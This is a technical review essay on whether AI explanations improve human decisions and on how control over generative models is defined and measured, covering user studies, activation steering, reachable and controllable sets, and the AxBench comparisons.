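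The news report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version of the study, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made evaluators less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, which substantially increased wrongful rejections, meaning rejections of ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The panel's view is only a stand-in for how well the ideas would have worked, but it is a reasonable standard for a first screening.

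A language model wrote these rationales, and its fluent text may not reflect how it reached its recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show that a faithful list of feature weights would have the same effect. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators went along with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, but such rationales can still be wrong.

Shorter explanations can fail too. In an experiment described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl had an AI predict from 134,436 biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read biographies and decided whether to override the AI. Some of the keywords behind its recommendations were relevant, such as "research" or "schools", and others were gendered, such as "he" or "she". De-Arteaga told ScienceBlog that the explanations did not lead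 to better or fairer decisions.

Someone who sees that the word "she" counted towards a prediction of "teacher" has good reason to distrust the model, but the woman described may well be a teacher. A bad reason shows that the model has a flaw, which is useful to a developer, but not which predictions are wrong.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

The evidence is mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which explanations made people rely more on the AI whether or not it was right, and others in which they reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. An experiment on car prices suggests how both can happen.

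In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. A random forest gave them advice, and 102 of them also saw SHAP values. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers tampered with some of its inputs to produce obvious mistakes. They counted how often people abandoned a correct first answer for wrong advice, and how often they abandoned a wrong one for correct advice. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the system seemed and how much responsibility it bore for the result.

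The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency was related to accepting wrong advice:

| Path | Estimated effect on accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the system's competence | +0.211 |
| Through assigning more responsibility to the system | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the system equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent accepted less wrong advice. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, which outweighed the benefit. The total effect on accepting correct advice was almost the same as on accepting wrong advice, at +0.174. People who found the system more transparent therefore switched to the AI's answer more often, whether or not it was right.

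The researchers assigned explanations at random but measured transparency, trust and responsibility without varying them, so people inclined to trust software may have both given high ratings and followed the advice. The explanations had a modest effect of 0.192 on perceived transparency. If they affected acceptance of wrong advice only by changing perceived transparency, their overall effect on it was tiny, about 0.192 × 0.173, or 0.03.

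Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which ordinary explanations failed to reduce over-reliance on advice and in some cases increased it. The researchers attributed this to people paying little attention to the explanations. They then tried "cognitive forcing", such as making people give their own answer before seeing the advice. This slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly because people rejected more wrong recommendations, but it did not significantly improve their overall performance, and participants liked it least.

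An explanation is more likely to help if people use it to check the model's advice instead of taking it as a sign that the model is competent, and if it contains something they would otherwise have missed. Guo and colleagues report a stronger claim by Fok and Weld, that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the recommendation. For example, if the explanation highlights the sentence that contains the answer to a question, the reader can check the answer in seconds. Guo and colleagues disagree with this claim. A statement that the model is often wrong doesn't let people verify any single recommendation, but it can still improve decisions by leading them to use their own knowledge.

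### Whether more accurate explanations help

Explanations might help more if they matched the model better. Baer and colleagues tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more correct, which is an early step in this argument.

Researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band was meant to highlight the part of the line the AI relied on. For some participants the band covered the right part exactly, while for others the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped that part by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time.

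| Correctness of the explanation | Accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness clearly matters, since people given the two least correct kinds of explanation did barely better than guessing. The difference in accuracy between people given 85% correct explanations and those given 100% correct ones could be due to chance, but it could also be as large as 15 percentage points. Even fully correct explanations helped only some people. Participants who received them tended to be either very accurate or close to guessing, and most could not describe the pattern the AI used.

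The artificial task had the advantage that participants could not use what they knew about birds or hotel reviews, so their success depended on the explanation. However, they only had to predict the AI's answer, not judge whether it was right. A loan officer who can predict that the model will refuse Mario a loan must still decide whether the refusal is right.

Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI only in the group that saw fully correct explanations. In the other groups, people who thought they understood the AI were no more likely to actually understand it. Since users rarely know how correct an explanation is, their satisfaction with it is a poor guide to whether it helps.

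### People who avoid explanations

Experiments usually show people an explanation, but at work people can often choose not to look at one. The economist Alex Chan studied this choice in experiments summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had rated one borrower low-risk and the other high-risk.

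About 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Those who earned a bonus when loans were repaid were more eager than others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew that the explanations might mention race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness checks, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people paid a neutral amount. When Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference almost disappeared. These participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination that might have made it harder to take the profitable option.

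A second experiment removed the question of fairness. The AI rated a borrower as high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

This should have made the explanation more valuable. A participant who knows about the certificate can discount the high rating if the gap caused it, or accept it if something else did. Without knowing about the certificate, a participant would have little reason to question the rating in either case. Yet the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

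Mario's loan officer likewise needed both the explanation and outside knowledge to see that the score was wrong. This is the best case for local explanations in decisions about individuals, but Chan's result suggests that many officers wouldn't think to ask for an explanation. A bank could train its staff to look at the main reason for a score and ask themselves what they know about it that isn't in the model's data.

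### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller thinks the problem starts with giving people a recommendation, because they tend either to fixate on it or to ignore it. An explanation then only justifies a choice the machine has already made. Even a counterfactual explanation gives reasons why another option isn't the best, but not why it might be right.

Miller compares two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never offers an answer. Miller proposes that software behave like Prudence, and calls this evaluative AI.

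If the officer was inclined to approve Mario's loan, such a system might list his steady income in favour, and his low savings and eight months of employment against. It would not display a 30% risk or a recommendation to refuse. The officer could then ask for the evidence on other options, such as a smaller loan. Miller argues that this suits experts, who decide by using intuition to narrow the choice to a few likely options and then looking for evidence that supports or refutes each one.

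An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from this evidence either, if the system computes it from features the officer already has. The case for evaluative AI therefore depends on how real people respond to it, and Miller's paper proposes the approach but does not test it. Indirect support comes from cognitive forcing, which also delays the recommendation, but it reduced over-reliance only slightly. Miller reports that only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster, but people may like the idea of Prudence more than the work it involves, since Buçinca's participants did not much like having to think first.

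Hiding the recommendation could also make decisions worse when the AI is better than people at the task, as it was in about two thirds of the comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2024. People in that position gain a lot from following the AI, and could lose much of that gain if they had to weigh the evidence themselves. Evaluative AI looks more promising where the decision maker has expertise or has information the model lacks. Miller limits it to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. That might include an unusual diagnosis, but not a bank's thousands of routine loan applications.

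### What researchers and practitioners report

Few researchers who invent explanation methods test them on users. The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness and only 11% included a user study. The percentages are approximate because a language model answered questions about each paper, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. The review left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

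The team, which includes Cynthia Rudin, also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Of these, 26 said that explanations had helped significantly (44.1%) or moderately (32.4%) in a recent project.

This is consistent with the experiments, because most respondents were not using explanations to decide individual cases. Their most common aims were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust (58.8% each), followed by debugging models (52.9%). Someone debugging a model can run further tests on a suspicious explanation, and one useful explanation may make up for many useless ones. A doctor with a patient waiting has less time for such tests. A commenter on Hullman's blog, whose thesis was on decision-support software in acute care, had yet to meet an acute-care clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure.

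The respondents also had little evidence for their optimism. Only 11.8% had run a user study, 23.5% had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. They were more likely to choose a method because it was easy to use or popular than because rigorous research supported it. If the aim is to increase trust, an explanation that makes people trust wrong advice will seem successful.

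## How control of a generative model is defined and measured

People who dislike what a generative model has produced often just want a different result. Whether they can get one depends on how much control they have over the model, and researchers have begun to measure that control.

### What people want to control

A generative model can give many different outputs for the same request, whereas a classifier should always give the same answer for the same input. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes this variety as a strength because it lets people explore. However, the variety also means that some outputs may not match the request. For example, someone who asks for a ten-word sentence may get a longer one, and an illustration of a bunny with a carrot may lack the carrot.

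*We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 51 professionals and collected 134 cases in which they wanted to constrain a language model's output. Some wanted a particular format or length, while others cared about meaning and style. Format matters most to developers, because a program that reads the output may fail if a bracket is missing. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reports that models often departed from the requested format and that each had its own preferred format, so switching models could break working code.

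In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (2025), Drosos, Williams and colleagues surveyed 38 employees of a large software company about AI-written explanations of spreadsheet work. The explanations covered the spreadsheet, not the AI. Respondents agreed that control over the response was important, and wanted controls that adapted to the task. In a follow-up study, 16 people compared a fixed menu of options with options that a model generated for each prompt. Participants preferred the generated options, but found it hard to predict how each would affect the answer. Both samples are small, and survey respondents rarely say they want less control.

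People also want to change one detail and keep the rest. This can be hard because one edit may require others. If someone changes a price in a picture of a receipt, the total should change too, but the typeface and shadows should stay the same. *Mind the Gap* (2026) distinguishes 19 types of requirements that arise from editing text in images.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A language model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A prompt changes these probabilities. A user can request almost anything in a prompt without access to the model's internals, but the output may not match the request.

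Length requirements are hard to meet because the model generates its first words before the end of the text is determined, and ordinary decoding never revises them. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), the best model for length met the requirement 53% of the time, while the best for JSON, a standard format for structured data, succeeded 98% of the time. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that adding a format requirement generally made models worse at hitting a target length, especially at 128 and 2,048 words, although one model improved. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures show which requests were hard rather than how often current models fail.

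Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour, which changes its weights. *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations* (2025) trained models on instructions with up to three format requirements, and the models then met such requirements better. But a requirement can conflict with its task, and training on such examples may do harm. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, add that nobody can list in advance every situation a model will meet, and that small later changes to the weights can undo the training. Fine-tuning makes the desired behaviour more likely but, like prompting, does not guarantee it.

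### Forbidding invalid tokens

Developers can guarantee a format by restricting which tokens the model may choose. Red Hat (2025) describes how vLLM, a program for running language models, does this with rules that range from a short list of choices to a full JSON template. Before each token, the software identifies which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and picks from the valid tokens.

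The finished output always satisfies the rule, but it may still be wrong. Suppose a question allows only "Yes" or "No", and the model gives "Probably" a probability of 70%, "No" 20% and "Yes" 10%. Forbidding "Probably" raises "No" to 67% and "Yes" to 33%. If the model would nearly always have continued "Probably" with "yes", the restriction has changed its most likely answer from yes to no.

The output can still break the required format if the model reaches its maximum length before closing the last bracket. The method also needs a rule that software can check as the model generates text, so it can enforce a list of allowed colours but not a friendly tone.

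### Guidance in image models

Many image models work by diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, using a network that estimates how much of the current image is noise. A common technique called classifier-free guidance makes the prompt count for more. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software combines them:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

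Here x is the unfinished image, c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. The strength of the guidance is w. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the software uses the estimate made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the estimates made with and without the prompt. If the two estimates for one pixel are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, w = 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, far above both.

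Raising the guidance strength w usually makes images match the prompt better but less varied, and very high values produce garish colours. No strength guarantees a match, because guidance can only amplify distinctions the network already makes. If the network's estimates for "seven cups" and "eight cups" are almost identical, raising w will not correct the count.

### Steering internal activations

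Steering changes the numbers inside a network while it runs. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To make the model more polite, for example, a developer can record the activations at one layer for polite texts and for rude ones, and subtract the rude average from the polite average. The result is a vector v, which the developer adds to the activations h at that layer whenever the model runs:

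h̃ = h + αv

The later layers then take h̃ as input. The scale α has to be chosen by trial, because too small a value has little effect, and too large a value gives the later layers activations unlike any in training, which may make the text repetitive or senseless.

A fixed vector pushes every activation equally, including those that need no correction. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a method that intervenes only when necessary. It first fits a linear "sensor" that reads a property, such as negativity, from the activations: ζ = Wᵀh + b. The developer sets an allowed range for ζ. If the reading is above the maximum, the method adds the smallest correction that brings it back:

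u = (ζ_max − ζ) · W / ‖W‖²

A similar formula applies when the reading is below the minimum, and the correction is zero when the reading is within the range. Suppose a layer has two activations, h = (2, 1), with W = (3, 4), b = 0 and a maximum of 5. The reading is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The correction is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), so the activations become (1.4, 0.2) and the new reading is 5.

This guarantees the sensor's reading at that layer, but not the output text. Later layers may undo the change, and the sensor may have learned to detect something that often accompanies negativity rather than negativity itself, as the wolf classifier learned to detect snow. In the results that Amo Alonso and Pavone reproduce, the method made the text of the language model Llama-3-8B less negative and kept it about as natural as before. It also slowed a simulated robot without making it fail more tasks.

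### Getting an output the model can produce

A user may fail to get the picture they want because the model can't produce it or because they can't find a prompt that does. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) separate these two causes in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. If a user would rate the ideal picture 10, the best picture the model can make 9, and the one they end up with 5, then the model's limits account for 1 point of the shortfall and the difficulty of controlling it accounts for the other 4. They call the second gap "steerability", which here covers any means of control, not only changes to activations.

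One study isolated the gap between what an image model can produce and what people can get it to produce. Ten models generated target pictures, and people had five attempts to recreate a picture with the model that made it, so the target was always something the model could produce. In total, 277 people worked on 554 pictures, and other people judged the results.

The judges rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants did not know the random noise used to generate the original picture, so an exact copy was unlikely, but letting them choose the random seed made no significant difference.

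The words people chose were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model made from it. People also learned little from their failed attempts. When a language model rewrote their first prompts without seeing any pictures, its best attempt achieved 52% of the improvement that people made in the same number of tries.

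In a smaller study, people were asked to make language models produce particular headlines, and judges were very satisfied with only 17% of the results. This test was stricter than ordinary use because participants could not use words that appeared only in the target headline.

Vafa and colleagues then let people choose between variations of a picture instead of rewriting the prompt. An algorithm trained on simulated users decided how different the variations should be. With 500 participants and an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, pictures improved on average more than twice as much from first to last as they did with prompting. The final picture was better than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for prompting. Poor control is therefore partly a fault of the interface, which developers can improve without a better model.

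### Reachable sets, controllable sets and calibration

Vafa and colleagues measured what people managed to do, while *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) examines which outputs a means of control could produce at all. The team, from Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, took its definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines such as aircraft.

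They treat a conversation as a control process. It begins with an opening x₀, such as a greeting. At each turn t the user supplies an input u, usually a prompt, and the model φ produces an output that depends on everything so far:

x_t = φ(x₀, …, x_{t−1}; u₀, …, u_{t−1})

A measure h then turns the output into a value, y_t = h(x_t), such as a character count, a formality score or the number of cars in a picture.

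- The **reachable set** from an opening contains every value y that some series of inputs can produce by turn t.
- The **controllable set** contains the values that are reachable from every opening. A looser version lets a share α of openings fail.
- **Calibration** is how closely the measured value follows the request.

In an example from the paper, a conversation has four possible openings, and the user asks for a sentence of one to ten words. Lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings. These lengths form the controllable set if α is 25%, but the set is empty if a length must be reachable from every opening.

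A model can be controllable but badly calibrated. If a model always produces 8 when asked for 3 and 3 when asked for 8, a user can get either number, but only after discovering the swap.

### How many samples are enough

Nobody can try every prompt, so GenCtrl estimates the reachable set by sampling. Like direct queries to a predictive model, this requires only the ability to run it. The method divides the scale into N bins, draws inputs at random, and records which bins the outputs fall into. It ignores bins that receive less than a share p of the outputs. To find all the others with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of samples m must satisfy

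m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

One sample misses a bin of probability p with probability 1 − p, so m samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the second term.

For a formality scale from 0 to 1 with 10 bins, and with p and δ both set to 0.05, log(0.005)/log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this case on the language model Gemma3-4B by comparing repeated estimates with 10,000 sampled responses. The guarantee held, and about 40 samples would have been enough.

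Rare outputs cost much more to find. For 8 bins with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 5,073 samples. (The paper prints 2,204 for this example, apparently because it mixed two kinds of logarithm.)

Controllability takes more work to estimate than reachability, because the user has to repeat the procedure for many openings and make each estimate more reliable so that the errors don't add up. With 10 bins, α = 0.1 and the paper's other settings, 64 openings with 204 samples each would satisfy its formulas, for a total of about 13,000 conversations.

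The published procedure keeps only the values reached from every sampled opening, which is stricter than the definition it is meant to estimate. With α = 0.1, a value reachable from 95% of openings should count as controllable, yet all 64 sampled openings would reach it only about 4% of the time. According to the paper, the estimate cannot leave out a controllable value, but in this case it usually would. Full coverage is therefore good evidence of control, but incomplete coverage might be due to a single opening. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a less strict rule, which keeps a value if enough of the openings reach it.

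### Results for language models

Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Another model wrote the openings, which were unrelated to the task. After each wrong answer, an automatic reply described the error, for up to five turns. The table shows how much of the requested range was controllable when the first prompt also included five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
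|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | Incomplete | 100% | Incomplete |

Without the examples, no model was fully controllable for formality. This is understandable, since without them a model has no information about how a particular scoring program assigns a score such as "25.65% formal". In one conversation, Qwen3-4B copied the style of the nearest example and scored 12.27%. After a reply that this was too informal, it wrote a new sentence on the same theme and scored 25.24%. In other conversations the models overshot, even though the replies included both the target and their last score.

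The most surprising failure is in controlling whether a model produces an even or an odd number. SmolLM3-3B usually produced the right kind, but a high average can hide a few openings from which the model never produces one of the two kinds. The paper is inconsistent about Gemma3-4B. Its main text reports strong results on this task, but its appendix says the model could not be fully controlled.

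The figures for word length understate the models' control. The tolerance was 0.1 letters on a scale eight letters long, which makes 80 bins. A perfect model asked for lengths spread evenly over this range would put 1.25% of its outputs in each bin, which is below the 5% cut-off, so the guarantee would not cover any of them. One of the five examples also gave the average word length of "Stop redistribution!" as ten letters, when it is nine. This may have contributed to the models' poor results for long words.

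Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage rose with size on formality, string length and word length. But without examples, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, whereas random outputs would miss by 0.33.

### Results for image models

The researchers asked image models for 0 to 20 objects of 80 everyday kinds on a white background. For the best model, FLUX-s, the correlation between the number requested and the number produced was above 0.9, but the typical error was 3.5 objects. Results varied widely with the kind of object.

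They also asked the models for an object in one of the four corners or the centre. The models tended to put it in the centre whatever the request. FLUX-s did produce objects in all five positions, so the appendix calls it theoretically controllable, but the main text says it failed to control location.

A model can produce every value of an attribute without giving users control over it. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced images across the whole range of colour saturation, from grey to vivid, so both were controllable by the formal definition. But the correlation between the requested saturation and the result was below 0.1, so a user who asked for 80% might get a very different level. The main text calls saturation uncontrollable, which matches what a user would experience.

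### What the tests leave open

A reachable value is one that some input can produce, but sampling can only find values that the chosen inputs produce fairly often. If one prompt in a thousand yields the desired output, 104 samples will probably miss it. "Unreachable" therefore means rare under the prompts the tester sampled. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees do not carry over to other prompts, openings or measures. Amo Alonso and Pavone overstate the guarantee when they say that such a certificate holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution".

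The result depends on the measure as much as on the prompts. An object detector counted the objects in the pictures, so if it missed a cup behind another cup, the error counted against the image model. For a quality such as "convincing" or "in my style", there may be no measure that a user would accept.

The results may also be out of date. The largest language model tested has 14 billion parameters, and in November 2026 Amo Alonso and Pavone were still using Gemma3-4B to illustrate the method. Since control improved with size, the best current models may well pass tests that these models failed. Anyone relying on a newer model would have to rerun the tests, which they can do with the team's free software.

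Real requests usually combine several properties. A user may want a letter that is formal, under 200 words and free of jargon. Dividing each of three properties into ten bins gives 1,000 combinations, though fewer if the properties tend to vary together. Cheng and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, such as whether an output is safe or unsafe, which needs only two bins.

The software keeps every conversation it samples, so a developer can look up which prompts produced which values. But it treats the model as a black box, so it cannot show what inside the model caused a failure.

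## Explaining an output compared with controlling it

When an image model draws nine cups instead of seven, its developer may want to know why, but most users just want seven cups. Explaining an output means identifying why the input led to it, while controlling it means being able to find an input, or a change to the model, that leads to a different output.

### Two demands on a model

People most often want explanations of predictions and control over generated content, so the table compares the two demands in those settings. It is a synthesis, not a published framework.

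| | Explaining a prediction | Controlling generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the output | Information for a decision about something outside the model | Often the finished product |
| Typical question | Why did the model give this score? | What should I change to get the picture I want? |
| How a user can judge the output | Compare it with outside knowledge, or wait for the outcome | Look at it, although any facts in it still need checking |
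| Remedy for a bad output | Discount it or contest it | Reject it and ask again |
| Test of success | The explanation matches the model, and people decide better | The output matches the request |

The remedies differ because a picture should match what the user wants, whereas a prediction should depend on the facts of the case. If a loan officer could keep asking until the model gave Mario a 14% risk of default, the score would be worthless.

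Counterfactual explanations fall somewhere between explaining an output and controlling it. Wachter and colleagues' method searches for an input that produces a chosen output, as does someone who keeps rewriting a prompt. But Mario's input is harder to change than a prompt, because he has to find the extra savings.

People sometimes need both an explanation of an output and control over it. A doctor might use a language model's summary of a patient's notes to choose a treatment. The doctor can ask for a shorter summary, but can't tell from the summary alone whether it leaves out an allergy.

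### Changing the words of a prompt

LIME deletes words from a review and records how the score changes. A generative model returns text or a picture instead of a score, so there is no obvious number for a local surrogate to predict. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, use the distance between two outputs as that number. Their method has four steps:

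1. Make altered copies of the prompt by removing or replacing words.
2. Run the model on each copy and measure how far the output has moved from the original output.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer in meaning to the original prompt.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the movement from the words that each copy keeps.

To compare two texts, the method represents each word as a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. The distance is the least total movement that turns one text's words into the other's. If Δⱼ is the movement of the output for copy j, δⱼ is the distance between that copy and the original prompt, and zⱼ records which words the copy keeps, the surrogate's weights θ minimise

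Σ exp(−(δⱼ/σ)²) · (θ₀ + θ·zⱼ − Δⱼ)²

This is LIME's weighted regression with a new quantity to predict, and it produces a heatmap of the prompt. For "What is the meaning of life?", the words "meaning" and "life" stand out. Dehghani's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2025), applies the same method to image editing. When the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing" was altered, an editing model produced snowy scenes if "snowing" remained and scenes without snow if it didn't.

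Dehghani and colleagues say that such heatmaps improve users' control. They can help a user decide which words to change, but not what to change them to, because they show only how far the output moves, not how it differs. If deleting "cheerful" from a request for a poem moves the output by 0.3, the new poem could be sad, angry or plain. A user would learn more from a single run by deleting the word and reading the result. In the thesis, one heatmap based on 60 altered prompts took two to six minutes.

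The surrogate's fit is also modest. With 32 altered copies of the question about the meaning of life, the surrogate accounted for about 70% of the weighted variation in distance for each of three language models. With 256 copies, which should give a better estimate, it accounted for between 24% and 43%. Adding up the effects of single words therefore does not explain most of the variation in the output.

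Other tests in the two works provide little evidence about whether the heatmaps are faithful. One compared them with the words that the researchers considered important, which measures agreement with people's expectations. A test of "faithfulness" correlated attribution scores with the three models' published benchmark results, but a model can do well on benchmarks whether or not a heatmap describes it correctly. When Dehghani added a few meaningless symbols to the end of prompts, the overlap between the old and new attributions averaged between 0.44 and 0.62, where 1 would mean no change. None of these tests measures whether people who see the heatmaps write better prompts.

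### Testing an explanation by acting on it

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also connect explanation with control by changing those activations. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that intervention should be a basic goal of interpretability. If a feature represents references to Paris, increasing it should make the model write more about Paris. This tests the explanation, and users can also adjust a feature that passes to change the model's output.

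They compared four ways of reading activations:

- A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to detect one concept.
- The **logit lens** treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one, which turns its activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
- The **tuned lens** does the same after a learned correction.
- A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Software then labels the features.

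The experiment used four language models with up to 8 billion parameters, 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco. The researchers increased the feature for a topic and checked whether the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Another language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

Stronger changes made the topic appear more often, up to a point, but also damaged the text. At the highest strengths, the models repeated themselves, sometimes writing "yoga" over and over. At strengths that left the text about as coherent as usual, the two lens methods succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time, and the other methods did worse. Prompting the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods. Prompting also generally worked better for more complex goals, such as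 writing in French. The logit lens could not be used for French because no single token stands for a language.

The probes controlled outputs poorly even though they had detected every topic with 100% accuracy on test sentences. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned patterns that were only correlated with the topic. They blame the autoencoders' results partly on bad labels, such as "references to coffee" for a feature that sometimes represented beans.

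A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The explanation may be wrong, or it may be right about what the activations contain while the method of changing them is too crude.

### Recognising a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, shows the gap between recognising and producing a concept more clearly. It tested methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to detect whether a text contained a concept and, separately, make a model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

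A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three things: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that fails completely on any of the three criteria scores 0, so a method can't do well by filling fluent text with irrelevant mentions of the concept.

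The detection score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
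| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Fine-tuning steered better than every method based on activations, with average scores between 0.62 and 0.74.

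A similar difference, between observing a feature and changing it, misled the managers in the subscriber example. A probe finds a pattern in the activations that accompanies a concept, but later layers may produce their output from something else. ReFT-r1 did much better because it was trained to change the output as well as to detect the concept.

Prompting had an advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Its score also rose with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders' scores hardly changed. Even 1.07 is only about half the maximum. Prompting controlled the output best of the methods compared but explained the least, because a prompt can work without showing what happened inside the model.

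Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that poor labels had held the autoencoders back. An autoencoder turns the activations h at one layer into features z and back into an approximation of h. To steer, they set feature f to a chosen value α and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Because the second conversion is linear, the result is

h̃ = h + (α − z_f) · v_f

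where v_f is the direction that belongs to the feature. This is an ordinary steering vector, except that the feature's label says what it is supposed to do. If the label is wrong, the user gets an unexpected result.

To get better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere, removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several Stack Exchange sites, steering with these features came close to the score that AxBench reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but it still scored lower than prompting.

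The new labels also named simpler topics than many in AxBench, and prompting scored higher on them too, so part of the gain came from an easier test. But autoencoder features were now rated nearly as high as prompting for including the concept, which was not true with the old labels. This is good evidence that many of the earlier failures came from inaccurate explanations of the features. Features chosen only for when they were active, without the check on their likely effect, worked nearly as well, so the gap between recognising a concept and producing it isn't inevitable. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

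### Hazards that a model detects but does not report

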